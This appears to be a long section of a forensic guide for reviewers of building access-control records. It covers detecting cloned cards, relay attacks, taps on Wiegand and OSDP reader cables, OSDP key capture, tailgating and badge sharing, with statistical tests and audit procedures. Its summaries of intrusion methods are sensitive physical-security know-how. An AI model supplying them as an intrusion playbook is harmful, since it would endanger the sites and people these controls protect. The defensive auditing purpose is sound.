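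The reviewer can test the readers without relying on the settings screen. The host enrols an old-type test card, and the reviewer holds it to a sample of readers that are supposed to reject that type. If the system records an event, even a denial, that reader is still reading old cards. An unenrolled card is less useful because some systems may discard an unknown number without recording it.

The result applies only to the readers the reviewer tried that day. Pavion (2024), summarising HID's security notices, warns that a malicious configuration card could make a reader accept less secure cards, although an intruder would have to tamper with the reader. Somebody could also change the setting back before the reviewer arrives.

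### Copied numbers, stolen keys and relays

After an intruder clones a card, both cards work until the host cancels their shared number. The intruder can use the copy at any time without going near the owner again. The badge records may then show the number at two distant doors within seconds of each other, or a denied read long after the owner returned the real card.

A copied cryptographic credential leaves the same signs, because a clone that passes the key check also sends the usual number. But if one key protects every card at the site, an intruder who obtains it may be able to imitate more people, including employees whose cards they have never been near. The reviewer then cannot rule out a clone by establishing that the real card never left its owner's pocket. An intruder who guesses card numbers may also leave a run of denials for cards that the host never issued, which is another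 reason to request denied reads.

A relay attack uses the genuine card without copying it. One person holds a device near the owner's card, perhaps on a train, while an accomplice holds another device to the reader. The devices pass messages between the card and the reader, so the genuine card supplies every response that depends on the secret key, and stronger encryption does not help. In 2013, Silberschneider, Korak and Hutter relayed messages between an AES-protected office access card and a reader over more than 50 metres.

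Haskins and Stevado also relayed communication with a Seos card over the internet, using about $880 worth of ordinary equipment. They opened a door in their laboratory with a card about 1,960 km away. Readers normally reject a card that takes too long to respond, but an unprotected message at the start of the exchange sets the time limit, and the relay could change that message. A card in the same city took less than a minute to open the door, and the distant card took one to three minutes. They tested two older reader models and could not rule out that HID's newer Signo readers have a defence. Jones and colleagues state that there were no published attacks on Seos as of January 2024, which is true of cloning but overlooks this paper.

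Haskins and Stevado suggest that card readers enforce their own short time limit. That would stop relays over the internet, but a fast relay inside one building adds much less delay. DESFire EV2 and EV3 cards have an optional Proximity Check, which times a rapid exchange between card and reader. Přeučil and colleagues describe two ways around it. First, the check runs only once, at the start, so if several cards share a key, a card near the reader can pass it before the relay switches to a distant card. Second, another researcher ran cards about 20% faster than normal and calculated that the time saved would allow a relay over at least 40 km. Přeučil and colleagues still recommend using the feature, with a different key for each card.

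A relayed read leaves a record that looks like any other and does not normally show the delay. But the accomplice must be within range of the owner's card each time the attacker opens a door, so getting through an outer door, a hall door and a cage takes three successful relays. A camera may show someone standing at a reader for an unusually long time. The relay also doesn't supply the PIN at doors that require one.

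### Looking for a card in two places

The most direct test for a clone is to look for one card at two doors too close together in time. If a card opens two doors 600 m apart within 40 seconds, its holder must have moved at 15 m/s, faster than the best sprinters. The reviewer should measure the shortest walking route between the doors and allow for clock error. If the doors are d metres apart, the recorded times differ by t seconds and the clocks may disagree by up to e seconds, the lowest speed that fits the records is:

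d / (t + e)

A possible clock error of 60 seconds reduces the speed in this example to 6 m/s, which a fit person can run. An error of 3 minutes 40 seconds would reduce it to 2.3 m/s, which is a jogging pace.

The test should compare entries by person as well as by card number. An employee with a card and a phone credential may have a different number for each, so a test by number alone would miss conflicts between a cloned card's entries and those the owner makes by phone. The reviewer needs the cardholder table to link both numbers to the employee.

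Suppose the reviewer flags speeds above 3 m/s and the doors are 600 m apart. This test would catch a clone only if the owner's and intruder's reads were less than 200 seconds apart, or 140 seconds after allowing for a 60-second clock error. If the owner uses doors at the distant location twice an hour at random times, the chance of a read there within 140 seconds before or after the intruder's entry is about 14%. With perfect clocks, the chance of catching the clone would be about 20%.

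The test is nearly useless inside a single building. Doors 60 m apart give a window of only 20 seconds, so a 60-second clock error makes it unusable. Between cities, the window is hours long, and an owner on shift in one city would almost certainly use a door during it. The reviewer therefore has good reason to request records from all the host's sites, even when only one is of interest.

### Anti-passback, leave and lost cards

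Anti-passback blocks a second entry on a card that has not been recorded leaving. If Marsh is in Hall 3 and somebody tries to enter on a clone of Marsh's card, the controller refuses the clone. If the clone goes in first, the controller refuses Marsh instead. A guard may assume a system error, reset the card's status and let Marsh in, so the reviewer should ask for a list of resets and look for cards that needed several.

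Some hosts set the rule to record violations without refusing entry, and many don't use it. A reviewer can apply it to the raw events afterwards if the area has readers for both entry and exit. Most violations will be innocent. Someone who follows a colleague out without using a card will break the rule on their next entry, and a fire drill can produce dozens of violations at once. The rule also misses a cloned card that is used to enter and leave while the owner is outside.

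Comparing badge entries with leave dates from the personnel system can reveal a clone even if the owner uses no doors that day. An entry during leave can also be legitimate, because people come in to collect a laptop or help with an emergency, or change their plans without updating the system. An entry to a server hall at night during a two-week holiday deserves more attention than a visit to reception on the first morning.

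For a lost card, the reviewer should establish when the owner last used it, when the owner reported it and when the host cancelled it. Whoever found or stole the card may have made any successful entries between the last genuine use and the report. The host is also at fault for entries between the report and the cancellation. A successful entry after the cancellation suggests that a controller was still using an old copy of the permissions.

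Delays of this kind are common. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group, worked with HID to survey 500 IT and security decision-makers. Of the enterprises surveyed, 94% said they could withdraw an employee's access within 24 hours, but 35% had experienced delays or failures in the previous two years. The survey covered computer accounts as well as doors, so the figure for cards alone could be quite different.

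The lost-card test is better at finding stolen cards than clones, because an owner whose card has been copied still has it and has nothing to report. The test can reveal a clone if the host has taken back and destroyed the original card. If that card's number later appears in a denied read, another card with the same number exists. It might be a clone or a duplicate from a supplier, and the host should find out which.

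### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a building has 5,000 card reads a day and the tests together wrongly flag 0.1% of them. That gives 5 false flags a day, or 150 in a 30-day month. Checking them at 20 minutes each takes 50 hours a month.

Suppose an intruder uses a clone once a month, and the tests have a 14% chance of flagging each use, as in the earlier example. The reviewer would see about one true flag every seven months, along with about 1,050 false ones, so a flag picked at random would have less than a one in a thousand chance of being the clone. A reviewer who has heard "the clock was wrong" a hundred times may accept that explanation too easily when a flag is real.

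Many false flags share a cause. If 60 of the 150 involve one controller, its clock is probably wrong, and the reviewer can correct the times and run the test again. The reviewer can also start with the doors that matter. If Hall 3 accounts for 200 of the 5,000 daily reads, it would produce about six flags a month at the same rate, few enough for the reviewer to check each one against camera footage before the host deletes it.

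Repeated flags on one card are more informative than single ones. If 150 flags a month fell at random on 1,000 equally active cards, only about one card every two months would get three or more in a single month. Real flags are less random, since a technician who works in two buildings will get more than a receptionist. But a card with three flags and no such explanation is a good one to investigate first.

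### A clone that passes every test

In an invented example, an intruder clones Marsh's card and learns that Marsh works from home on Thursdays. At 09:10 one Thursday, the intruder enters Hall 3, where Marsh is allowed to go, and leaves through the exit reader at 09:50. Marsh is not on leave and the card is not missing. Marsh uses no other door that day, so there is no impossible journey, and the entry and exit satisfy the anti-passback rule.

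The badge records contain nothing to flag, because the only record of the card that day is a believable visit. Lowering the speed limit or adding more months of data would not help. An intruder who knows the owner's habits can arrange such a visit quite easily, and an insider will usually know them. Only evidence from another source could expose the clone, such as camera footage or a login from Marsh's home at 09:20.

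### Could radio fingerprinting help?

Two cards with identical data still differ slightly in their antennas and circuits, and these differences alter the signal at the reader slightly. Radio fingerprinting measures this signal and compares it with an earlier measurement of the genuine card. In principle it could expose a clone even in the Thursday example. It might also expose a relay, because the device at the door is not the genuine card.

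In *CADRE*, Sarpong and Guo (2026) cite earlier work suggesting that card fingerprinting can help against cloning, but they point out that it authenticates only the card, not the person holding it. Marsh's card would still pass if a friend used it. To address this, their system lets people enter a PIN by placing a small coil on different parts of the card. Its 98.2% acceptance rate is for recognising those placements, not for detecting clones.

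Their work also shows why fingerprinting would be difficult at ordinary doors. The same placement produced noticeably different signals on different cards of the same model from the same maker. They note that readers add variations too, so a fingerprint taken at the badge office might not match at Hall 3. They collected their data with laboratory radio equipment, whereas a host would need a suitable receiver at every door. If such a system wrongly rejected genuine cards 1% of the time, a building with 5,000 reads a day would have 50 false alarms, ten times as many as in the earlier calculation.

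Fingerprinting cannot help with past entries either, since ordinary badge records do not include the radio signal. It would also give little protection against a dishonest host, which could register a clone's fingerprint as genuine. For now, a reviewer worried about clones should press the host to turn off old card types, replace default keys and require a PIN at the most important doors.

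## Testing for interception between reader and controller

PINs and hard-to-copy cards give much less protection if an intruder can reach the cable behind the reader. The cable carries card numbers and often PINs, and anyone who can send messages on it may not need a card. How much a reviewer can find out afterwards depends largely on whether the cable uses Wiegand or OSDP.

### What a Wiegand message contains

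Wiegand uses two data lines, D0 and D1, and a shared ground. Both data lines normally stay at a high voltage, usually 5 volts. The reader sends a 0 by briefly pulling D0 low and a 1 by pulling D1 low. Jones and colleagues give typical timings of 50 to 100 microseconds for each pulse and one millisecond between bits.

A common format has 26 bits: 8 for a facility code, 16 for the card number and 2 parity bits for catching errors. The facility code usually stands for a site or customer. The format allows 256 facility codes with 65,536 card numbers each. The table shows the message for facility code 10 and card number 1234.

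| Part | Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| First parity bit | 0 | Makes the number of 1s in the first 13 bits even (here 2) |
| Facility code | 00001010 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| Card number | 0000010011010010 | 1024 + 128 + 64 + 16 + 2 = 1234 |
| Last parity bit | 0 | Makes the number of 1s in the last 13 bits odd (here 5) |

The reader sends these bits in order, as 7 pulses on D1 and 19 on D0, in about 26 milliseconds. If electrical noise changes one bit, a parity check fails and the controller can reject the message. Parity doesn't prevent forgery, because anyone who knows the format can calculate both parity bits. Some makers use longer proprietary formats, but a device can replay a whole message without decoding it.

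The 26 bits do not identify the reader, include a time or counter, or distinguish the original card from a copy. The controller supplies the door and usually the time. If a device on the cable sends the same bits at 03:00, the controller creates the same record as if the cardholder had come to the door then, so a reviewer cannot tell from that record which happened.

Readers with keypads send key presses over the same data lines as card numbers, so a device on those lines can record a PIN along with the card number and replay both. A PIN still helps against an intruder who has only copied the card, but not against one who has tapped the cable at that door.

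### Devices on the wire

Researchers have publicly demonstrated interception devices since 2007. Franken (2007), in the DEF CON talk *Biometric and token based access control systems*, showed custom hardware that attacked the wiring instead of the card. The device collected card numbers as people used the door. Franken could then return, present an ordinary card, and have the device send a stored number in its place. Hackaday's *Defcon 15 exploiting authentication systems* (2007) reported that only a plastic cover and two screws protected the wires in most readers.

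The device could also stop the reader from working for everyone else and later restore it. *Physical Access Control Systems*, Franken's slides for a 2008 version of the talk, outlines later designs that could detect whether a card was valid by monitoring the wire for the reader's light, or send reports to their owner over a mobile phone network.

At the 2015 Black Hat security conference, Evenchick and Baseggio presented *Breaking Access Controls with BLEKey*, which described a device that could likewise record and replay card numbers and disable a reader. In the accompanying white paper, they noted that newer HID equipment had added security features but still sent its data onward unencrypted. By 2023, a ready-made interception device cost $79.

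Better cards do not prevent interception between the reader and the controller. A reader may complete an encrypted exchange with a DESFire card and then send the card's number down the cable unencrypted, as eWeek noted in its report on Franken's talk. This is still relevant because Wiegand is the most widely used link between readers and controllers, according to Jones and colleagues. Most of the 16 readers they compared support it, including recent models, so a host can install new readers and secure cards without making the cable more secure.

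### What OSDP adds

OSDP replaces Wiegand's one-way pulses with messages in both directions, sent over a two-wire line that several readers can share. HID, Mercury Security and Lenel created it in 2008, and the Security Industry Association, a trade body, took it over in 2012. IEC's *Alarm and electronic security systems* (2020) made it an international standard.

The controller polls each reader, typically several times a second, and the reader answers with a card number, some other report or a message that it has nothing to report. The controller can therefore detect when a reader has failed, lost power or lost its connection, because the reader stops answering. The reader can also report that someone has opened its case. In the conference talk *OSDP & PACS*, security tester Højgaard (2023) points out that the shared line can be up to a kilometre long with over 100 devices, so an intruder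 who reaches one point on the cable may be able to interfere with many doors.

OSDP's optional encryption is called Secure Channel. The reader and controller share a secret base key, which they use to set up each session. *Badge of Shame*, a Black Hat talk (Petro, 2023), describes the opening messages. The controller sends a random number, and the reader replies with another random number and a value that only a device with the key could calculate. The controller checks that value and sends back a different one for the reader to check. Both then use temporary keys for that session, so a card read recorded in one session can't be replayed in the next.

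The controller must first get the base key to the reader. A new reader starts in "install mode" and accepts a default key published in the standard. The controller uses the default key to open a channel and sends the reader its permanent base key. The reader should then leave install mode. Zephyr Project's *CONFIG_OSDP_PD_SCBK*, documentation for an open-source operating system that supports OSDP, makes the user responsible for ensuring that this happens only in a controlled environment. The default key gives no protection against an intruder already listening on the cable, who can look it up.

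### Weaknesses that Bishop Fox found

Bishop Fox's *Badge of Shame*, a written account from the security firm where Petro worked, describes five weaknesses in OSDP.

Encryption is optional in OSDP, so a product can support OSDP without it. Bishop Fox bought an Axis A1001 controller advertised as supporting OSDP and reported that it lacked the security features. Højgaard found that the same model could use Secure Channel, but only through a complicated programming interface, not the ordinary settings screen. The difference hardly matters to a reviewer, since few hosts would have turned it on. Even on better products, the host has to enable encryption on each device, according to *What to do about OSDP vulnerabilities for access control*, a response to the research from the manufacturer Genetec.

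An intruder may also be able to make the controller communicate without encryption. When a reader connects, it sends the controller an unencrypted list of its features. A device on the cable can alter that list so that the reader appears not to support encryption, and some controllers then continue in plain text. Bishop Fox advises setting the controller to refuse unencrypted readers, although some products may not have this setting.

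The third weakness is leaving install mode on. Some controllers stay in this mode until an administrator turns it off, and while it is on, a device on the cable can request and receive the base key.

Weak keys are a problem with products more than with the standard. Programmers often copy sample code that contains a simple key. Bishop Fox described a list of 768 obvious keys that an intruder could try. It expects products that have passed the Security Industry Association's OSDP Verified tests to avoid weak keys, but Højgaard describes those tests as mostly checks that a device works as specified.

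The last weakness is the hardest to fix, because OSDP has no secure way to deliver a new key over the cable. An intruder can attach a listening device, disable the reader and wait for the host to replace it. When the controller sends the new reader its key, the listening device records it. The intruder can decrypt later traffic, and every setting may still show encryption as on.

Bishop Fox's defence is to take each reader to the controller and set its key over a short cable that nobody could have tapped, before mounting it at the door. Bishop Fox admits this is "a huge pain". A reviewer can ask the host how it set the key on the last reader it replaced, and few hosts are likely to have done it this way.

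*OSDP attack tool (and the Elvish word for friend)*, the technical notes that accompany the research, lists lesser problems. The code that authenticates each message is only 32 bits long, which is barely enough to make an attack impractical, according to the notes. Each message's type is never encrypted, so intruders can tell when somebody uses a card even if they can't read its number. That could help them learn when a hall is usually empty.

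Højgaard also asks whether hosts use the same key for the reader at the bicycle shed and the one at the vault. If they do, an intruder who steals the outdoor reader and extracts its key can attack the cable at the vault. Some older installations create a similar risk by calculating each reader's key from one master key and an identifier that the reader sends openly. The standard now discourages this method.

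### The maintainers' advice and later versions

The closest thing to a reply from the standard's maintainers seems to be general guidance. The Security Industry Association's *Implementing OSDP Access Control?* (2026) recommends always using Secure Channel, allowing unsecured communication only during initial setup, and testing Secure Channel on a bench before installation. If the installer sets the permanent key during that test, the key never has to cross the cable at the door, which is close to Bishop Fox's defence. The guidance does not state this or explain how to replace a failed reader safely.

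The guidance also tells hosts to keep a list of every reader's address, serial number, firmware version, location and Secure Channel key. Most of this would be very useful to a reviewer, but hosts should store the keys separately because anyone who obtains the full list could decrypt the traffic at every door.

Later versions of the standard have not clearly solved the problem of intercepted keys. Version 2.2, current when Bishop Fox presented its research, already had what the Security Industry Association (2020) called clearer instructions for Secure Channel. The Security Industry Association (2024) announced that version 2.2.2 corrected errors in the short-lived 2.2.1 and introduced proper supervised inputs, which help a controller tell a damaged wire from an ordinary open or closed contact. Neither change would stop a listening device from recording a new key.

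Transparent Mode is more promising. The reader passes a smart card's messages through to the controller, so the card's secret keys can stay on the protected side of the door, and the cable carries the card's encrypted exchange instead of a plain number. Højgaard found only one verified vendor supporting it in 2023 and mentioned licensing restrictions. In March 2026 the Security Industry Association (2026) confirmed that the whole industry could use it. It will probably take years to reach many buildings.

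The Security Industry Association (2026) reported in July that 222 products from 32 companies and brands had passed its OSDP Verified tests since 2020. The host may still have misconfigured a product that passed.

### Signs of a tapped cable

OSDP gives a reviewer more to look for than Wiegand, even without encryption.

| Sign | Wiegand | OSDP | How the sign can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader case opened | Only if the installer connected a separate tamper wire | The reader can report it over the data line | The intruder taps the cable elsewhere, or the host has turned the alarm off |
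| Reader disconnected | Usually none, because a disconnected reader is as silent as an unused one | The controller can record the reader as offline | The interruption is too short, or the event never reaches the access server |
| Faulty or conflicting messages | At most a parity error | Warnings in the controller's diagnostic log | The host does not collect the log, or the controller overwrites it |
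| No reads at a busy door | Visible in the raw events | Visible in the raw events | The intruder works when the door is normally quiet |
| A read with no matching video | Visible if a camera covers the reader | Visible if a camera covers the reader | The intruder holds up a card, or the host has deleted the footage |

The last sign comes from comparing badge records with video, and it may be the only one a Wiegand replay leaves. If the record shows a card read at 03:00 and the video shows nobody at the door, something sent the card number without a card. But Franken's device used an ordinary card as its trigger, so a camera would have shown a person holding up a card and walking in. The reviewer would have to recognise that this person was not the cardholder named in the record.

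Alerts under OSDP are less reliable than the standard suggests. Højgaard found that tamper alerts on the Axis A1001 had to be configured before they worked and did not cover disconnected wires, which had a separate, not very useful alert. Another controller, which Højgaard did not name, let readers go offline without an alert when it received random traffic. Faulty messages could freeze that controller and stop its tamper switch from working.

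The reviewer can test the alerts during the visit by having the host disconnect one reader for a second, then ten seconds, then a minute, and finally open its case. If the raw events show only the one-minute interruption, an intruder could have connected a device in ten seconds without the system recording it. A device that only listens may not need to interrupt the line.

Most offline events will have innocent causes. Suppose 200 readers each go offline once a month on average, and 160 of those 200 events come from controller restarts, which disconnect all of a controller's readers at once. Software faults will account for some of the other 40. NVD's *CVE-2023-21405* (2023), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw that Højgaard found in some Axis door controllers and intercoms. A malformed OSDP message could crash the door-control software, leaving doors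 temporarily unable to open or close. The reviewer should check whether the host has installed the fix.

A reader that went offline deserves more attention if the host then replaced it. In an invented example, the reader at Hall 3 East goes offline at 22:10 on a Tuesday, and a technician fits a new one the next morning. Two weeks later, Marsh's card opens the door at 03:12. A worn-out reader and a late shift would explain these events, but so would an intruder who broke the reader to capture the replacement's key. Bishop Fox advises treating every tamper alarm as a possible attack and staying on high alert when a reader suddenly fails. A reviewer should get the maintenance records for replaced readers and inspect the cables at those readers first.

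### Opening readers and checking encryption

The host's technician should open the readers while the reviewer watches and compares them with a photograph of an untouched reader of the same model. The reviewer looks for anything between the reader's wires and the building cable, including extra joints and small circuit boards, and checks each reader's serial number against the host's list. Opening the case should also produce a tamper event.

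The inspection has to continue along the cable, because an intruder can attach a device anywhere between the reader and the controller. Manufacturers commonly allow Wiegand cables to run up to about 150 m, and most of the cable is usually hidden in walls and ceilings. The reviewer should at least inspect the junction boxes, the accessible ceiling spaces and the controller cabinet, and note any section of cable that runs through an area open to visitors or other tenants.

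The technician may also find a converter between OSDP and Wiegand. The Security Industry Association suggests using converters to connect OSDP readers to older Wiegand controllers during a gradual upgrade. Part of the route then still uses Wiegand, even though the host can truthfully say it has OSDP readers. Højgaard found that one converter, before it had set up Secure Channel, would accept an unencrypted card read and pass it to the Wiegand side.

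This kind of inspection can find an added device but not altered software inside a reader. Makers often seal the electronics in resin, and Højgaard concludes that auditors mostly have to trust the vendor.

To check encryption, the reviewer should start with the controller's settings. *Secure Channel*, part of the documentation for the open-source OSDP library LibOSDP, describes a strict setting. Under it, devices do not operate without Secure Channel, nobody can turn Secure Channel off, and devices reject both the default key and keys calculated from a master key. A setting that allows Secure Channel without requiring it gives none of these guarantees.

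Some products also show whether a reader has connected securely. Genea's *How to enable secure channel with OSDP readers* describes a status that changes to "Linked" when the controller and reader have set up a secure channel. This status is better evidence than a product brochure, but it does not show that the controller would refuse an unencrypted reader.

Two tests can check the encryption between reader and controller. In the first, the host's engineer connects a spare reader with encryption turned off, and the controller should reject its card reads. In the second, the engineer watches the line with a diagnostic tool while someone uses a test card. If the card number is readable, encryption is off. The second test needs an actual card read because routine polls on Højgaard's test devices were unencrypted even with Secure Channel on.

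Neither test shows that the key is secret. An encrypted line could still be using the default key or one that an intruder has recorded. Højgaard notes that confirming a reader has left install mode requires interfering slightly with the system, so the reviewer should schedule this check for a maintenance visit. If a key is in doubt, the host can replace it using Bishop Fox's short-cable method. This protects future messages but does not authenticate older badge records.

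### How many readers to open

Suppose an intruder has altered one of a building's 200 readers. If a reviewer opens n readers at random and always recognises an altered one, the chance of finding it is n/200. Opening 20 readers therefore gives a 10% chance. A 95% chance requires opening 190, which takes 47.5 hours at 15 minutes each.

If k of the 200 readers are altered, the chance of finding at least one is:

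1 − C(200 − k, n) / C(200, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The table gives the smallest sample that reaches each chance.

| Altered readers among 200 | Sample for at least a 50% chance | Sample for at least a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 190 |
| 2 | 59 | 155 |
| 5 | 26 | 90 |
| 10 | 14 | 51 |

Random sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find a widespread problem, such as an installer having left encryption off at many doors, but a poor way to find a single interception device, which may be all an intruder needs. The figures also assume that inspections never miss an altered reader. If the reviewer recognises an altered reader only 80% of the time, opening all 200 gives an 80% chance of finding a single one, so no sample can reach 95%.

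It is usually better to open every reader that matters. If 12 readers control the routes to Hall 3, inspecting them all takes about three hours. The reviewer can add readers with unexplained offline events or recent replacements, plus a few at random so that the host cannot predict the whole list. The reviewer should name the readers only on arrival, since someone who knows the list in advance can remove a device the night before. Inspection will not find a device removed weeks earlier, but fresh screw marks or a repaired cable may justify a closer look at the video from that door.

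## Testing for tailgating and badge sharing

An intruder may follow an employee through a door or borrow a badge instead of copying a card or tapping a cable. Tailgating and badge borrowing take no technical skill, and better cards and encrypted cables do not prevent them.

Someone who tailgates through a door is missing from the badge records, which are otherwise accurate. If they borrow a badge instead, the records show a complete entry under the owner's name. A colleague entering alone can also scan Marsh's badge so that Marsh appears to be at work.

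| What happens | Badge entries | People who go in |
|---|---|---|
| Marsh goes in alone | 1 | 1 |
| Marsh goes in and somebody follows | 1 | 2 |
| A friend goes in on Marsh's badge | 1, in Marsh's name | 1 |
| A colleague uses both badges and goes in alone | 2 | 1 |

A lent badge does not affect the totals. The other two practices affect them in opposite directions, so if each happens five times in a day, the number of entries still matches the number of people.

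### Careless, deceived and colluding cardholders

Most people who hold a door for somebody are probably being polite. Elon University's *Protect your building access* gives the example of an employee who lets in a colleague carrying boxes of doughnuts. The colleague might have lost their job that morning. Even if they still work there, the system has no record that they entered.

Tailgaters often pose as delivery workers and ask somebody to hold the door, according to *Social Engineering Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World vs. Cyberspace* (2022). A false story can also persuade people to hand over their keys. For *Physical location of smart key activators* (2018), Bullee, Montoya and colleagues sent 27 students to the offices of 116 employees at the University of Twente. Each student claimed to work for the facilities department, asked to test the employee's electronic office key and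 offered to take it downstairs for reactivation. Of the 116 employees, 68 (58.6%) handed over the key, and nobody went with the student to the activation point.

The study covered academic staff in two university buildings, and none reported any training in resisting this kind of deception. Data center staff might resist it better, but the students had only a short script, and a real intruder could prepare a more convincing story.

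A cardholder who colludes in badge sharing knows that the record will be false. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer accused of stealing AI trade secrets, describes an example. In late December 2023, Google learned that Ding had given a presentation to investors in Beijing as chief executive of a Chinese start-up. Investigators then watched video from the entrance to Ding's office building and allegedly saw another employee scan Ding's badge while Ding was in China. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* quotes the indictment as dating the scans to 4, 6 and 8 December. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for the scans.

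On the last of those dates, Ding was already answering a Google investigator's questions about uploaded files. Google also had a system that compared badge reads with the locations of network logins and raised an alert if they conflicted. According to the indictment, the discovery came from the video, not from an alert. Such a comparison can only work on days when the absent employee logs in from somewhere else.

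Ding was convicted in 2026 of stealing trade secrets, and the badge scans were not among the charges. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that a judge threw out part of the conviction in August, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

Badge records alone do not show whether the cardholder involved was careless, deceived, colluding, or acting under threat. A careless or deceived employee will usually tell a reviewer what happened, if they remember, but a colluding one has a reason to lie.

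### How often it happens

Undercover tests show that strangers can get into secured government buildings, but the published results rarely include how they did it. In 2017, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, tested two campuses of NIST, the agency that publishes the physical access controls described earlier. A congressman quoted by Federal Times (2017) said GAO's agents succeeded in all 15 attempts. According to Nextgov's *NIST's Physical Security Falls Short, Undercover Audit Finds* (2017), GAO's public report did not describe which areas they reached. GAO (2017) called the tests "nongeneralizable", so they do not give a success rate for all of NIST or for other buildings.

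GAO has since tested Department of Veterans Affairs medical facilities, and its investigators entered nonpublic areas, such as offices and treatment rooms, at 8 of 16 (Government Executive, 2026). Some may have followed an employee and others may have found a door unlocked, so this is not a tailgating rate either. The Homeland Security inspector general found weaknesses in access controls for secure airport areas but withheld the details (*Covert Testing of Access Controls to Airport Secure Areas*, 2019).

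The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Northeast Area Environmental and Physical Controls Site Security Review* (2019) reports that an auditor with no visible badge walked into a controlled area at one mail processing center. The area contained computers connected to the postal network. Nobody challenged the auditor, because staff assumed the auditor worked in the plant. The audit team also found two entrance doors propped open and eight loading dock doors open and unattended.

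In *Piggybacking robots*, a controlled experiment by Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, a robot asked people to let it into university buildings. Individuals let it in 19% of the time and groups 71%. When the robot posed as a food delivery service, individuals let it in 76% of the time. People may treat a robot differently from a human stranger, but the effect of the delivery disguise is consistent with the usual account of how tailgaters operate.

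The only evidence of how often people tailgate in ordinary workplaces comes from surveys and anecdotes. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, found in its survey *What's Important About Access Control Systems?* that 61% of respondents had experienced tailgating. In a survey of US adults by Alcatraz, which sells face recognition for doors, 37% said somebody had followed them through a secured door. A practitioner quoted in IPVM's *Fined For Allowing Tailgating* once counted 63 people entering a university residence hall on a single card read at lunchtime, when the building also housed a food hall.

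A host's count of reported incidents is a poor measure of how often tailgating happens. In ASIS International's *Excelling at Security Controls and Visibility* (2026), 65% of security professionals reported fewer than one unauthorised entry a week that required action. Those reports would not include tailgaters whom nobody noticed. Boon Edam, a maker of security entrances, found that 74% of the organisations it surveyed did not track tailgating.

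### Turnstiles, mantraps and counting sensors

An ordinary door stays open long enough for several people to enter on one card read. Barriers are designed to admit one person per read, and many also record whether only one person passed.

A mantrap is a small space between two interlocked doors. A person uses a card at the first door and steps inside, and that door must close before the second can open. Sensors check that only one person is inside, and the system may also require a PIN or fingerprint before it releases the second door. A complete record would include both door openings, the sensor results and any override by a guard.

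| Barrier | What it can record | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Waist-high turnstile | Each passage, with an alarm for a second person | Somebody climbs over or follows closely, and no guard responds |
| Full-height turnstile | Each rotation after a card read | Two people squeeze into one compartment |
| Mantrap | Both doors' openings and the number of people detected | A guard overrides the sensor |
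| Overhead counting sensor | The number, direction and time of passages | It counts two close people as one, or a person with a trolley as two |
| Weight sensor | Pass or fail, and sometimes the weight | Two light people stay under the limit |

Suppose a weight sensor in a mantrap has a limit of 130 kg. Two people weighing 60 kg each would pass, while a 100 kg technician carrying 35 kg of equipment would not. Some systems can instead compare the reading with a weight stored for each cardholder. That makes it harder to bring in a second person, but someone using a borrowed badge would still pass if they weighed about the same as its owner.

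The reviewer should request the barrier's own event records, because the access server may receive only the card read. An alarm for a second person is of little use if nobody responds, so the reviewer should also ask what the guards did about a few recent alarms.

Independent measurements of these barriers' error rates seem to be scarce, and a manufacturer's figure may come from tests of people walking through one at a time. The reviewer can test a barrier by having pairs of people try to pass on one card read. As with the test passages, if the barrier catches all of 60 attempts, its miss rate is unlikely to be above 5%. The volunteers should include people of different sizes, some with bags or trolleys.

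The test should also cover routes around the barrier. A server rack won't fit through most mantraps, so equipment usually comes in through a loading dock or a wide door. A host can have an excellent mantrap at the front and open dock doors at the back, like those at the mail processing center.

### Biometric checks

Biometric checks make badge lending harder, but they do not stop tailgating on their own, because a person who passes the check can still hold the door for someone else.

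In a one-to-one check, Marsh presents a card and a finger, and the system compares the finger with Marsh's template, a stored set of measurements. In a one-to-many check, Marsh presents only the finger, and the system searches everybody's templates. Searching more templates gives a stranger more chances of a false match. If the false-match rate were 1 in 100,000 per comparison and 2,000 people were enrolled, a stranger would have about a 2% chance of matching somebody in a one-to-many check, but only a 0.001% chance of matching a particular cardholder in a one-to-one check.

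NIST publishes error rates for face and fingerprint matching software, but it measures them on stored images. Results at a door also depend on lighting, dirty fingers and how close a match the host requires. A looser setting rejects fewer employees by mistake but accepts more strangers. The reviewer should ask what the setting is and when it last changed.

It also matters where the system stores the template and makes the comparison. If the template is only on the card, the host may have no copy, which is better for privacy but means a reviewer needs the card to check the template. Anyone who can write a valid card may be able to put their own fingerprint on it. If the reader stores templates and makes the comparison, the reviewer should find out who can add templates and whether the system records each addition. The cable behind the reader is also still a weak point. In a central system,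 an administrator could enrol a friend's finger under Marsh's name, and the friend would pass every later check. The administrator log should show the second enrolment, if the system records such changes.

To test the fingerprint check, two volunteers swap cards and try the door. The system should refuse both and record why. The reviewer should also request the list of people the host has exempted from the check, often because their fingerprints don't scan reliably. Their badges work without a matching fingerprint, so anyone who borrows one can use it.

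### Comparing people counted with badge entries

In an invented example, a sensor at the main entrance counts 1,000 people going in during one day, but the badge records contain only 980 entries through that door. The other 20 people are unexplained.

Suppose a door sensor counts 1,000 people going in and the badge log records 980 entries. The 20 extra people could all be tailgaters, but a small sensor error could also produce the whole gap. If the sensor counted 2% too many, about 980 people went in and there is no real gap. If it counted 2% too few, about 1,020 people went in and the real gap is 40. A reviewer who knows only that the sensor is accurate to within 2% can't tell where the real gap falls between 0 and 40.

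Collecting more days of data does not help if the error always goes the same way. After 30 such days the gap would be 600, and a 2% overcount could still explain it. Random errors are less of a problem because they tend to cancel out. If the sensor makes an error on 2% of passages, and is as likely to miss a person as to add one, the typical net error over 1,000 passages is:

√(1,000 × 0.02) ≈ 4.5

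A gap of 20 would then be hard to attribute to sensor error. The reviewer can find out which kind of error the sensor makes by comparing its count with a count of people on video. If the reviewer counts 500 people and the sensor registered 510, the sensor probably overcounts. But ten extra counts are a small sample, so the long-run overcount could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to nearly 4%, or about 9 to 36 extra counts for 980 people.

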